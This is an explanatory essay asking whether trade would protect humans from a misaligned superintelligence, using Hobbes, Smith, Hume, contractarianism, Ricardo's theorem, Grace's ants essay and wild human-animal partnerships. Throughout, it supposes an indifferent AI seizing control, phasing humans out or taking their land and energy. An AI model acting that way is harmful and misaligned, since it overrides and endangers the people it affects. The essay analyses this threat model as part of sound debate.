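# Would trade protect humans from a superior AI? Animals, comparative advantage and the power to bargain

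## The argument that humans could trade with a stronger AI and animals cannot trade with us

People debating AI often use how humans treat animals to predict how a much stronger AI would treat humans. Humans are cleverer than other animals and have penned them, eaten them, put them to work and cleared their habitats, mostly without ill will. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every task, including strategy and the use of force. Its relation to humans might be roughly like that of humans to cattle.

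One reply is that this comparison leaves out trade. Cows have never offered a farmer anything in return for their lives, and humans could make a superintelligence an offer. The reply matters most for a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not want and, in the simplest version, gives human welfare no weight at all. An AI that was fond of people would look after them without a bargain. An indifferent one might still leave them alone, or even feed them, if that paid. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

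1. Animals fare badly at human hands partly because they cannot make, understand or keep agreements.
2. Humans can make, understand and keep agreements.
3. Humans would have something to offer that a superior AI wants, such as their labour or their knowledge.
4. A self-interested agent prefers an exchange that benefits it to no exchange.
5. So a self-interested superior AI would deal with humans in situations where humans merely use animals.

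Most of the dispute is about the step from 4 to 5, because trade can be better for the stronger party than no exchange and still worse than theft. Premise 1, which has a long history, is also weaker than it looks.

### Why animals make no bargains

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts", Thomas Hobbes defined a contract as a mutual transfer of rights, and a covenant as a contract in which at least one side performs later and is trusted in the meantime. He thought covenants with animals were impossible because both sides must accept a covenant, and animals do not understand human speech, so they can neither accept rights nor transfer them. He also thought nobody could make a covenant with God except through revelation or an authorised go-between, because otherwise nobody could know whether God had accepted. A superintelligence that answers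 in plain English would easily pass this test of mutual acceptance.

Hobbes allowed for bargains between very unequal parties. He thought a prisoner of war who promises a ransom must pay it, because the prisoner gets to live and the captor gets money. Trade protects the weaker party in this case because the captor can't collect a ransom from a prisoner he has killed.

Speech alone does not make agreements safe, though. Hobbes held that without a common power over both parties, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant of mutual trust, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish either side. He was also writing about people he thought were roughly equal, since even the weakest man can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. A superintelligence would remove most of that equality,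 and it is hard to see who would be sovereign over it.

Adam Smith drew the same distinction between humans and animals by looking at trade, in *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He thought two greyhounds running down a hare only appear to cooperate, because both happen to want the same hare at the same moment. Nobody, he wrote, ever saw one dog deliberately swap a bone with another. A spaniel that wants some of its master's dinner can only fawn. People sometimes fawn too, but nobody has time to befriend everyone whose help he needs, so people appeal to the butcher's and the baker's self-interest instead. In Smith's terms, the trade argument claims that humans would deal with a superintelligence as customers deal with a butcher, while animals depend on humans as the spaniel depends on its master.

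Smith suspected that bartering follows from reason and speech. If so, any two kinds of being that have both could in principle trade. He also noted that a strong mastiff gets no benefit from a greyhound's speed, because dogs have no way to pool their talents. A later editor of the text joked that it was unclear why a dog would want to exchange one bone for another. The point is fair, because gains from trade (the amount by which an exchange leaves the two sides together better off) come from differences between the traders. Two dogs with identical bones would gain nothing by swapping them.

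### Hume's creatures who can reason but not resist

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a case that challenges premise 1. A rational species lives among humans but is so much weaker in body and mind that it can never resist them or make them feel its resentment, however badly they provoke it. Hume thought that the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and the creatures could own nothing in their own right: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

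This follows from Hume's view of justice, which is that people have rules about property and promises because the rules are useful. Nobody would need property if goods were endless, or promises if everyone were generous enough to help unasked. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, and there secure property encourages people to work, and keeping promises builds the trust on which commerce depends. But where one side can take whatever it likes without inconvenience, the rules do nothing for that side, and Hume saw no reason why it would follow them.

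The creatures in the example are rational. As the philosopher Annette Baier observed in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), they can obey orders, hand over possessions and resent their position. Presumably they could also propose a deal and stick to it, but that would not help them. So if Hume is right, the inability to make agreements is at most half of an animal's problem, because a cow that could talk would still be unable to hurt anyone who broke a promise to it.

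Some work is hard to extract by force, but Hume writes as if the strong could compel any service they wanted. If a creature had skills or knowledge that its masters could get only with its cooperation, it would have some bargaining power even if it could not fight. The trade argument could still apply to such a creature.

Hume says plainly that humans are in this situation with regard to animals. He adds that Europeans' great superiority over the American Indians tempted them to imagine themselves on the same footing there, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the Europeans were mistaken. Yet they treated the American Indians this way even though the American Indians could talk, promise and trade.

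*Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) reports the political philosopher Brian Barry's comment that humans might fit Hume's description of the weak species if they met a species with advanced technology. Humans would then have only gentle usage from that species to rely on. Zagorac considers this a weak protection even when humans are the strong side, because people feel the sentiment Hume called humanity for every creature that can suffer, but act on it mostly for those close to them. A misaligned AI of the kind described above would not have the sentiment at all.

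### Morality as a bargain, and who gets left out

The best-known modern descendant of these ideas is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier is a contractarian, someone who holds that moral rules are justified because those who live under them would agree to them. Cook (2015) explains the theory in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*. It starts with people who want only to satisfy their own preferences. Each does better if everyone stops grabbing whatever they can in every encounter, so it is rational for each to accept limits if they have good reason to expect the others to do the same. They settle the terms by bargaining, and each concedes as little as possible.

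Gauthier also rules out bargains that start from predation by the strong on the weak, for a practical reason. People who agree out of desperation have no motive to keep their word, so the strong side has to use resources on threats, and the arrangement is unstable. This is a good reason among humans because policing one another takes them a lot of effort, so it is much weaker for an AI that could police humans with almost none.

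In Gauthier's theory, other people are valuable to someone only so far as that person gains by dealing with them. Gauthier accepts that, as Cook describes it, a purely self-interested person has no reason to agree on rules with disabled, poor or frail elderly people if they cannot add to the common surplus. On the usual reading, the theory also excludes animals. The philosopher Eggers points out that the agreement in theories like Gauthier's is hypothetical, so being unable to voice agreement cannot by itself exclude anyone. What a party can contribute to the others matters more, so the trade argument depends less on premise 2 and more on premise 3.

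Martha Nussbaum objected to this whole tradition in *Frontiers of Justice*. In Zagorac's summary, she argued that Hume's conditions exclude people with physical and mental disabilities, women and animals. On this view, a theory of justice is flawed if it leaves out those who most need protection. Baier had made the related point that those too weak to help make the rules can still be protected by them. Children, for example, do not make the laws, but they can hold rights under laws that adults agree on.

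In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), Barry rejected Hume's account as a theory of justice, because a rational contract for mutual advantage is not the same as what can survive impartial appraisal. But he found its explanatory power impressive as a theory of when moral constraints will in fact be effective. He thought it accounted for what victors in battle have traditionally done to the vanquished, for the near-extermination of native peoples by European settlers, and for the human record with animals. The trade argument is a prediction about how a self-interested AI would behave, so it is no safer even if Nussbaum is entirely right about what the strong owe the weak.

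Contractarians have looked for ways to give the weak moral standing. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that the theory can give many animals enough standing to require decent treatment. Cook describes how third parties could provide standing. If enough people care about children or the severely disabled and refuse to cooperate with anyone who mistreats them, even an egoist has a reason to treat them well. Cook objects that this standing is derivative, since it depends entirely on other people's concern. Humans beside a superintelligence would have it only if other powerful agents cared about humans and the indifferent AI needed those agents' cooperation.

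### Comparative advantage

Premise 3 is that humans would have something to offer. Economists have a standard answer to the objection that a superintelligence could do everything better itself. David Ricardo's theorem, from the early nineteenth century, is that two parties can both gain from trade even when one has an absolute advantage in everything, meaning that it can make every good with fewer resources than the other needs.

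Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, gives a clear worked example of the theorem in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), though he denies that it would save Earth's sunlight. In his example, two invented countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
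| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work for 30 of each, without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work for 30 of each, with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both goods faster than Sylvania does. If Freedonia spends 16 hours making 60 buns and 9 hours making 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, Freedonia can trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country then has the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted, and both have worked less than they would have without trade.

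The explanation is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns per hot dog, so it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs even though Sylvanians are slower at making them. Trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both sides better off, and the example uses a rate of 2.

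Only the ratios matter here. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both goods, it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it made, and there would still be a price that suited everyone. The theorem appeals to people who hope to trade with a superintelligence because a large gap in ability does not, by itself, eliminate the gains from trade. But the result depends on several assumptions, and the same numbers can illustrate what happens when each one fails.

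- Each side may decline. The theorem compares trading with not trading, and never with taking. If Freedonia simply seized the 15 hot dogs, it would need 17 hours of work instead of 25. So it does better by robbery whenever the robbery costs it less than 8 hours.
- Each side keeps its resources. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If it could save two by building bun factories on Sylvania's land, after the expense of conquest, it would gain more by clearing the Sylvanians out. An AI might likewise compare what humans could sell it with what it could build from the land, energy and materials that humans use.
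- The workers go on existing. Suppose that 30 hot dogs and 30 buns are what the Sylvanians need to stay alive, and that they can work only 40 hours. Even at the best price Freedonia would accept, they need a little over 43 hours, and they starve. Yudkowsky puts most of his weight here: in his view the arithmetic simply takes for granted that everyone's labour continues to exist.
- Dealing is cheap. Economists call the expense of finding a partner, explaining the deal, checking the work and enforcing the terms a transaction cost. In the version where Freedonia is a thousand times faster, the whole exchange saves it 3.6 seconds. Reading one letter from Sylvania would use that up.
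- No cheaper supplier exists. The lowest price the Sylvanians can accept, 1.5 buns, costs Freedonia 24 minutes of work. A machine that turned out hot dogs in any quantity for less than 24 minutes of Freedonian time apiece would leave Sylvania without a customer, however much Freedonia liked hot dogs.

Ricardo's theorem still holds, but it only describes how two parties can best divide their work when both are secure in their persons and property. Whether humans would be secure alongside a superintelligence is the point in dispute.

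### Four conditions for trade to protect the weaker side

Hobbes, Smith, Hume and the arithmetic each give one condition that the weaker side needs. Real dealings between unequal parties meet these four conditions in very different combinations.

1. The weaker side can make itself understood. It has to grasp what the other side wants and get its own terms across, at a cost that does not eat up the gains.
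2. It can hold property and keep promises. Without property it has nothing secure to sell or to be paid in, and if nobody can rely on its word, every deal has to be settled on the spot.
3. Its output exceeds its upkeep. Upkeep here means everything that keeping a worker alive uses up, including land and energy that could serve another purpose, and the stronger side will set the output against the cheapest substitute it can find.
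4. It can make taking costly. Fighting is one way. Hiding, spoiling the goods, refusing to work in future and calling on a stronger ally are others.

The usual trade argument rests on humans' ability to speak and make promises, and on comparative advantage to show that they would have something to sell. It gives much less reason to think that humans would have the power to bargain, and usefulness alone is a poor substitute for that power. A dairy cow is useful but cannot resist the farmer. He keeps her alive for as long as her milk is worth more than her feed, on terms she had no part in setting.

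## Ants: work people would pay for but cannot ask for

Ants get even less from people than dairy cows do. Nobody feeds them, and people poison them when they come indoors. So when someone suggests that an advanced AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, a common retort is that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, took the retort literally in *We don't trade with ants* and asked why we don't.

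Most of what ants could offer people is work, and people can't seize work by killing the worker. At best they would get some dirt and a little of the food the ants had taken from them. Grace therefore thinks that what she suspects is most people's explanation for why we don't trade with ants is broadly wrong. They assume that humans are so much bigger and cleverer that ants have nothing we want, and that if they had, we could just take it. This treats trade as a swap of objects with fixed value, which a strong party might as well steal.

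### What a million ants could earn

Grace lists many jobs that ants could do. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. They could carry glue to a crack in a water pipe, or dig a tunnel for a new pipe so that nobody has to dig up the lawn. They could check a foundation for rot, look for smoke inside a wall, or track the scent of explosives, and they would make excellent spies. Many people would also pay them just to stay out of the kitchen.

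Grace then estimates a wage. An ant eats about 2 mg a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kg. That much sugar costs around $3, which she rounds up to $5 because the ants might need extra to give up foraging for themselves. To estimate how much the ants could carry, she uses meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5 kg bandicoot (a small Australian marsupial), it moves about 70 g a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50 g bread roll. So a colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, compared with roughly $35 an hour for a human cleaner.

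Grace is open about how rough this estimate is, and she takes the ants' appetite from what she calls "a random website". She calculates the wage for a million ants, but takes the rate of work from a colony whose size she doesn't give. At 2 mg per ant a day, 70 g of meat would feed only 35,000 ants. Either the colony on the carcass was far smaller than a million, in which case its daily food would cost about ten cents, or most of its members were busy elsewhere. Either way, ants are better value than she assumes. On the other hand, 1.5 kg is the weight of the whole bandicoot, including skin and bones, so the ants carried off less than 70 g a day. Tearing flesh off a carcass is also not much like searching a floor for crumbs.

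The comparison with the human cleaner is shakier. At $35 an hour, $5 buys about eight and a half minutes of sweeping. A person with a broom might not need much longer than that for a small cafeteria, and would also clean up the spilled coffee. Somebody also has to put out 2 kg of sugar every day, forty times the weight of the crumbs, and check the floor afterwards. If that takes nine minutes, that labor costs more than the ants do. Hygiene is also a concern.

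So hiring ants to clean the cafeteria is probably a bad deal. This doesn't weaken Grace's argument much, because she chose the cafeteria as one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people. Cleaning the outside of a skyscraper is much harder for a human than sweeping a floor, but she expects it to be about the same for an ant. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten for the skyscraper and still leave something to gain. She needs only a few jobs like that to support her claim that ants have something to sell.

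### What stands in the way

Her own view is that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, and she suggests that this problem may have three layers. We share no signals with ants, so we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. Even if we could, they may have too few concepts to understand an offer. An ant may also lack the memory and lasting identity to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. This last problem is worse with a colony, since the ants that turn up tomorrow may not be the ones that agreed today.

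Some deals would need very little of this. Grace's example is telling the ants that if they all leave the house now, we will put a plate of honey in the garden, or at least not slaughter them. Suppose poison and the bother of using it cost a household $20, and the honey costs $1. If the ants leave, the household is $19 better off and the ants survive, so both gain from the trade even though the ants have no skill to offer beyond walking away.

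How good this is for the ants depends on their outside option, the economists' term for what a party gets if no deal is made. Here the household chooses the ants' outside option, which is poison. Ants that believed the threat would leave without any honey. They might point out that killing them costs $20 and offer to go for $1, but most householders would call that extortion by trespassers. Ants that had lived for years on an empty plot might get a fairer hearing from someone who wanted to build there. Even so, the builder would have no selfish reason to pay more than the price of poison, however much the nest was worth to the ants.

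Grace doubts that a superintelligence would be unable to trade with us just because we couldn't grasp most of its concepts, as ants can't grasp most of ours. Two parties only need the concepts that the deal itself uses, and "Go over there and we won't kill you" uses very few. That seems right, but sharing few concepts still limits which deals are possible. A drug company can hire an outside laboratory to make a compound without saying which disease it is for, because the order is easy to specify and the result is easy to check. Humans could work for a superintelligence on those terms, but they would be poor judges of whether the work was in their interest.

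One objection is that an ant nobody can ask for anything is useless in practice, so our treatment of ants is still a fair sample of how the powerful treat the useless. Grace partly accepts this. But she thinks a creature that can't communicate is more completely useless than one that is only unskilled, because the unskilled creature can still get out of the way when someone warns it. Humans could at least do that for an AI.

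Payment for moving away isn't much to live on, though. The most an indifferent AI would pay humans to move is what it would cost to remove them by force, and that cost falls as the AI gets stronger. Humans can also be paid only once for leaving a given place.

### Would people really trade with talking ants?

One reply to Grace is that she puts too much weight on communication, since ants lack the intelligence for most of the jobs on her list. An ant crew that spoke perfect English would still have to plan the cleaning, judge when the floor was clean enough, and find the bin after the janitor had moved it. The correction is fair, and Grace's second layer already allows for some of it. Many of the jobs might need no more understanding than a trained dog has, but even that is a lot for an ant. Her contrast with humans still largely holds, because humans understand far more than dogs do.

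Another reply is that people can already send ants a few signals, and mostly use them to deceive. Poison bait works because ants mistake it for good food. Someone who learned more of the ants' chemical language might use it to make better bait, or to lay a scent trail that leads ants to the work but not to any sugar. Signals can support honest cooperation between species, as some wild animals show, but they can be used just as easily to cheat.

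Grace is right that we can't take an ant's labour by force today, but that is partly because the communication barrier that prevents us from hiring ants also prevents us from threatening them or giving them orders. If we could communicate with them, we might tell them to clean the pipes or die. In the discussion under Grace's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lorenzo Buonanno relayed a blunt version of this reply, that slave owners did not trade with slaves. Slave owners shared a language with many of the people they enslaved, and used it to command them.

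On Grace's numbers, even a person with no scruples might prefer paying ants to enslaving them. Of the $5 wage, $3 is food, which an owner would have to provide anyway if enslaved ants had no time to forage. Slavery would therefore save about $2 a day, minus the cost of watching a million ants inside a drainpipe. This result depends on supervision being expensive, and there is no reason to expect that it would be for a superintelligence supervising humans.

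Honeybees pose a different problem for her argument, because people use them heavily without their agreement. Beekeepers move hives by truck, breed queens by artificial insemination and kill queens that perform poorly. They blow smoke into the hive, which makes the bees fill up on honey as if a fire were coming and leaves them less able to sting. At the end of the summer, they take the honey and replace it with cheap syrup.

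In the same discussion, a commenter called Robin argued that this is still a trade, one that has become established over evolutionary time. Honeybee hives have multiplied while many other bees have declined, and in Robin's view an exploitative exchange still counts. By that definition, every animal that breeds well in captivity has made a bargain, including the battery hen, so the possibility that an AI might make one with us is no comfort. Bees have one advantage over the hen, because a colony can swarm and leave. A keeper who wants to keep the colony has to provide a hive that the bees like at least as well as the alternatives nearby.

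Bees are useful to people without being able to communicate, because what they do anyway happens to be what people want. The same is true of a few ants. Grace's list mentions that farmers have used ants against pests since about 400 AD, presumably without communicating with them. Communication matters for the rest of the list, where people want ants to do something they would not otherwise do, or to do it somewhere else. So her diagnosis holds for most of the jobs, but she hasn't shown that ants would get wages for them if they could talk.

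### Humans as the ants

The remaining replies dispute what Grace infers about AI, not her account of ants. Grace herself concedes that, while ants can do many things people can't, AI systems will probably at some point be able to do everything humans do. She writes that we will then be less useful to them than ants could be to us if ants could communicate. She even wonders whether AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with humans, since it would probably be better than we are at working out how to talk to ants.

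Her remaining hope is that AI might become very powerful before it can do every human job, which would leave humans some niche uses for a while. More recently, Grace (2026) has described AI as the industrialisation of cognitive labour, which until lately came almost entirely from human brains. She expects this labour to become far more plentiful and much cheaper soon. If so, the niches would probably have to be in physical work, or in things that an AI wanted from humans in particular, rather than in thinking.

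Rob Bensinger, another participant in the forum discussion, doubts that there will be any such interval. He thinks biological humans are the best physical tools for only an extremely narrow range of goals, and that an AI that kept people only for their physical and mental work would eventually phase them out. He expects that any AI strong enough to take control would already gain by doing so. A commenter called Teddy replied that AI currently can't do anything without humans, and that nobody had explained to him how that would change.

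Bensinger's claim about the interval seems too confident. An AI could conceivably win control through one special skill, such as breaking into computer systems, while it still needed people to repair power lines. It would then have a selfish reason to keep those people alive. But Teddy's point gives no reason to think this dependence would last, and the AI would have a strong reason to end it. An AI as capable as all of human civilisation could build replacements for its human partners, and might then have better uses for the humans' land and energy.

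The comparison with ants makes humans' position look better than it is. People still can't build a robot as small, cheap and reliable as an ant, so a talking ant would have little competition for work inside pipes. A human on a generator bicycle can negotiate and keep a promise to pedal all day, but is still a wasteful way to make electricity. An AI might also prefer to alter its workers, breeding or engineering people who ate less and asked for less, just as someone who wanted a tidy kitchen might find it easier to breed tidier ants than to learn their language.

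Even where human work had some value, the effort of arranging it might outweigh the benefit. If an AI thought a thousand times faster than a person, a reply that took a minute would feel like a wait of nearly seventeen hours. The AI could do other things in the meantime, but some jobs can't wait. It would also have to break the work into steps that humans could follow and design parts that they couldn't assemble wrongly. At some point, it would be easier for the AI to do the job itself. The cafeteria has the same problem on a small scale, because nine minutes of human attention cost more than a day's work by a million ants.

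Trade is also worth less when the other side may not keep its promises. An ant that had agreed to leave the house might be back in a week, and the householder would still have to buy poison. Humans understand promises much better, but some would take "leave or die" as an insult and devote themselves to sabotage, even if they had no hope of winning. If one worker in a hundred was like that, and the AI couldn't tell which one, it would have to guard against all of them.

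## Honeyguides, dolphins and killer whales: cooperation without language

If people fail to trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, as Grace thinks, people should cooperate more successfully with animals that can exchange a few signals with them, and in a few places they do. Wild honeyguides lead people to honey, wild dolphins drive fish towards people's nets, and killer whales once helped whalers hunt larger whales. Nobody tamed these animals, and they were free to leave.

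*The ecology and evolution of human-wildlife cooperation* (Cram, van der Wal and colleagues, 2022) counts a case as cooperation when a person and a free-living animal adjust their behaviour to each other and both benefit. Vultures that eat people's rubbish don't count, because they don't coordinate with anyone. People may have cooperated like this with up to 16 wild species, but the cases known to be active today involve one species of bird and two of dolphin. In each, the animal finds the food and a person with tools puts it within reach of both.

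### The bird that leads people to honey

The greater honeyguide is a small brown bird of sub-Saharan Africa that can digest beeswax. It rarely gets any on its own, because wild bees often nest in crevices high in trees and sting ferociously. People can deal with the bees but struggle to find the nests. In 1588 João dos Santos, a Portuguese missionary in what is now Mozambique, noticed a bird slipping into his church to nibble at the candles. He wrote that it also led men to bees' nests.

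The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) describes a typical hunt. The bird gives a special call to get people's attention, then flies from tree to tree towards a bees' nest. The hunters follow, sometimes for over a kilometre. They hoist a bundle of burning twigs and leaves to smoke out the bees, usually fell the tree, and chop the nest open. They take the honey, and the honeyguide eats the wax they leave behind.

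People call the birds too. Yao honey-hunters in the Niassa reserve in northern Mozambique make a loud trill followed by a short grunt, written "brrr-hm". Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether this sound means anything to the birds. According to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*, Spottiswoode went with two Yao hunters on 72 searches for nests. On each search they played a recording of the honey-hunting call, the hunters shouting arbitrary words, or another bird species.

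| | Other sounds | "Brrr-hm" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a honeyguide led the party | about 33% | about 66% |
| Chance of finding a nest that way | 17% | 54% |

So the call doubled the chance of getting a guide and roughly tripled the chance of finding a nest. Judging from these figures, guides also reached a nest more often after the proper call, about four times in five instead of about half the time. But if the researchers divided the searches evenly among the three sounds, each fraction comes from only about sixteen guided searches, so this last difference could easily be luck.

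Honeyguides prefer the call that local honey-hunters use, so they are unlikely to have simply been born with a liking for trills and grunts. Spottiswoode and the anthropologist Brian Wood found this in a second study, described in the University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds*. The Hadza of Tanzania call honeyguides with a melodic whistle, and birds in the Hadza's hills were over three times more likely to cooperate with someone giving that whistle than the Yao call. In Niassa, birds were almost twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the whistle.

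The calls seem to work like words, since almost any sound would do as long as everyone in the area used the same one. A honeyguide learns which sound comes from people who open nests, and a hunter who invented a new one would attract fewer birds. The local choices may still have practical reasons. The Hadza whistle sounds like a bird, so it is less likely to frighten game, while the Yao call sounds human and may scare away elephants and buffalo.

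The honeyguide does its part first and nobody enforces the deal, so it runs the risk Hobbes pointed out, that the other side won't do its part. People usually have no reason to withhold the wax, because they can't digest it. But the Hadza bury or burn much of it, believing that hungry birds will lead more hunts. Wood told NPR (2016) that people reward the birds in some places and reduce their reward in others, so the relationship involves some manipulation as well as mutual benefit. The Hadza still get an estimated 8 to 10 percent of their diet from hunts led by honeyguides, so the birds evidently keep guiding them for less wax than the nests contain.

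Some African traditions hold that a cheated honeyguide takes revenge by leading people to a dangerous animal. Cram and colleagues point out that this belief could keep hunters generous even if it is false, which it probably is. In *To Bees or Not to Bees*, Lloyd‐Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025) looked at hundreds of interactions in Mozambique and found three in which a honeyguide led people to a snake and one in which it led them to a dead mammal. The birds flew and called as they do when leading people to bees, and the researchers think punishment is an unlikely explanation.

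### Dolphins and net fishers at Laguna

At Laguna in southern Brazil, fishers with cast nets line the edge of a canal between a lagoon and the sea. The water is too murky for them to see the mullet they want to catch. Bottlenose dolphins herd the fish towards them, and the fishers throw their nets when a dolphin makes a sudden deep dive close by. The practice is more than a century old.

Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, tracked the fishing with drones, sonar, underwater microphones and GPS wristbands on the fishers. When dolphins were present, the odds of catching any mullet were 17 times higher, and the fishers caught nearly four times as many fish. The estimate of 17 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 4 to over 300. The evidence on timing is more convincing. In fewer than half of the encounters,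 a dolphin gave its cue and the fishers threw their nets promptly and in the right place, but these encounters produced 86% of the mullet caught. In these encounters alone, the sonar also showed more fish near the fishers around the time of the cue.

*Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* (Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the catch could be explained by plentiful fish drawing both dolphins and fishers. It used a machine-learning model to count the mullet in sonar images from 14 days in 2018. More mullet did mean a bigger catch, but coordination with the dolphins had an effect about 2.4 times as large, and the number of dolphins at the site didn't follow the number of mullet. This is fairly good evidence against that explanation, but it isn't an independent replication, since the two studies took place at the same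 beach and had several researchers in common.

The dolphins' gains are harder to establish, because nobody has managed to count the fish they eat in that water. Cantor and colleagues found that after a well-timed cast, the dolphins stayed underwater longer and made more of the rapid clicks they use when closing in on prey. Sonar recorded some dolphins pulling mullet out of the nets, and 61% of the experienced fishers interviewed said they could feel this happening.

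Over 12 years of boat surveys, dolphins that worked with the fishers also had a survival rate about 13% higher than those that didn't. The cooperative dolphins spend more of their time near the fishing beaches, while the others roam the whole lagoon, where other people set illegal nets. The dolphins that don't cooperate are 3.3 times more likely to get entangled in these nets and drown. Avoiding the nets is therefore the best-measured benefit of cooperation for the dolphins, and better feeding may have little to do with their higher survival.

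Dolphins and fishers now work together less often than they did when the surveys began in 2007, and the decline has coincided with falling mullet catches in the region's industrial fishery. In simulations by Cantor and colleagues, the practice continues and the dolphin population holds steady at around 55 animals if mullet stay plentiful and fishers stay interested. In the worst case, the mullet stock crashes and the practice dies out in 40 to 60 years. Paying fishers to continue and removing illegal nets saved the partnership in the simulated crash only when done together.

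### Killer whales and whalers at Eden

The third case, cooperation between killer whales and whalers, has ended. Each June, killer whales came to Twofold Bay, by the town of Eden in south-eastern Australia, and herded humpbacks and other large whales into it. Some of the killer whales slapped their tails in front of the whaling station until the crews came out, by day or night, in nine-metre rowing boats. The killer whales wore the prey down by biting its fins and lips and throwing themselves across its blowhole, and the whalers killed it with harpoons and lances. The whalers then anchored the carcass and left it for a day or two. The killer whales ate the lips and tongue, and the whalers came back for the rest.

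People in Eden called this the Law of the Tongue. Reeves, Totterdell and colleagues (2023), in *Ancestry testing of "Old Tom," a killer whale central to mutualistic interactions*, doubt that respect for a law explains much of the arrangement. Killer whales elsewhere also eat the tongue first, and the whalers may have thought it worthless. Whalers in a rowing boat would also have struggled to keep a pod of killer whales away from a carcass.

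Reeves and colleagues worked with Steven Holmes, a custodian of the traditions of the Thaua, the Aboriginal people of the bay. According to Thaua oral history, their ancestors hunted with the killer whales, and gave them the tongue, long before Europeans arrived. Commercial whaling began there in 1828 and made the existing partnership profitable. Aboriginal men made up a large part of the crews.

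The killer whales began to disappear towards 1920, and the last of the regulars, Old Tom, washed up dead in 1930. Accounts of why they left differ. Cram and colleagues mainly blame settlers who deliberately killed two of the killer whales, after which the pod left, but they also give some weight to the shortage of whales and to petroleum, which reduced demand for whale oil. Reeves and colleagues list other candidates, including the departure of the Thaua from the bay and a fight over a carcass in which Old Tom lost some teeth. The evidence is mostly local memory and old newspapers, and may never settle the question. If the killings were the cause, a few people destroyed an arrangement the whole station relied on, and the killer whales imposed the only penalty they could by staying away.

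Old Tom's skeleton is in the town's museum, and Reeves and colleagues extracted DNA from a tooth and the jawbone. He was genetically closest to the killer whales living around New Zealand, among those they could compare him with. Much of the variation in his genome didn't appear in any of the others, and the researchers found no clear descendants. They suggest that the Eden group may have died out locally. Reeves put it more strongly in a later article, *Killer whales that once cooperatively hunted whales with whalers are likely extinct*. The earlier, more cautious claim seems wiser, because heat and sunlight had badly damaged the DNA, and relatives could survive in populations that nobody has sampled.

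### What replaces a contract

These animals can't make promises, but their arrangements can work without them, partly because the reward comes soon, within seconds at Laguna and a couple of days at Eden. A partner that gets nothing finds out quickly and can try something else. Each side also needs the other, or at least does much worse alone. In Spottiswoode's fieldwork, honeyguides helped with nearly three-quarters of the 149 nests that the Yao found, so the hunters would have found far fewer without the birds.

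Cooperation is also easier when the two sides want different parts of the prize. Honey-hunters have little use for wax, and whalers had little use for tongue, so they could give these to the animals at almost no loss. At Laguna, both sides want mullet, which makes the arrangement more delicate. The review *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* suggests that when fish are scarce or coordination is poor, the arrangement could come to benefit only one side, or one side could even start stealing from the other.

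Both sides have to learn the signals. Young dolphins pick up the technique from their mothers and other dolphins. Honeyguides are probably born with some tendency to guide, but they can't learn the local call from their parents because they grow up in the nests of other species. The fishers need practice too. In about 12% of the encounters at Laguna, they saw a dolphin's cue but threw their nets too late or too far away.

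These animals have a little of the bargaining power that Hume overlooked, since nobody can force a wild honeyguide to reveal where the bees are. People don't have to feed the bird, so even a little help from it is worth having. But being able to withhold that help doesn't get the bird much. The Hadza, for example, burn the wax it would eat.

The animals also cannot use these signals to discuss anything outside the hunt. A dolphin at Laguna can show fishers where the mullet are, but it cannot make its help conditional on their clearing the illegal nets from the lagoon. Nor could the killer whales at Eden ask for an assurance that nobody would shoot them, though humans in their position could at least have asked.

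### How the arrangements end

van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues (2022), in *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation*, list four things that a partnership needs: a willing person, a willing animal, a suitable environment, and knowledge on both sides of how to work together. Losing any one of them can be enough.

People often lose interest first, because they find an easier way to get what the animal helped them get. Beehives and cheap sugar replace wild honey, as engines replaced horses. Younger people go to school or find other paid work and never learn to follow the birds. In some places people still want honey, but the authorities have removed the hunters to make a national park. Honeyguides in many parts of Africa still try to guide people who no longer know how to respond, or no longer care. Where people stopped following the birds several generations ago, the birds have largely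 stopped guiding, according to many reports.

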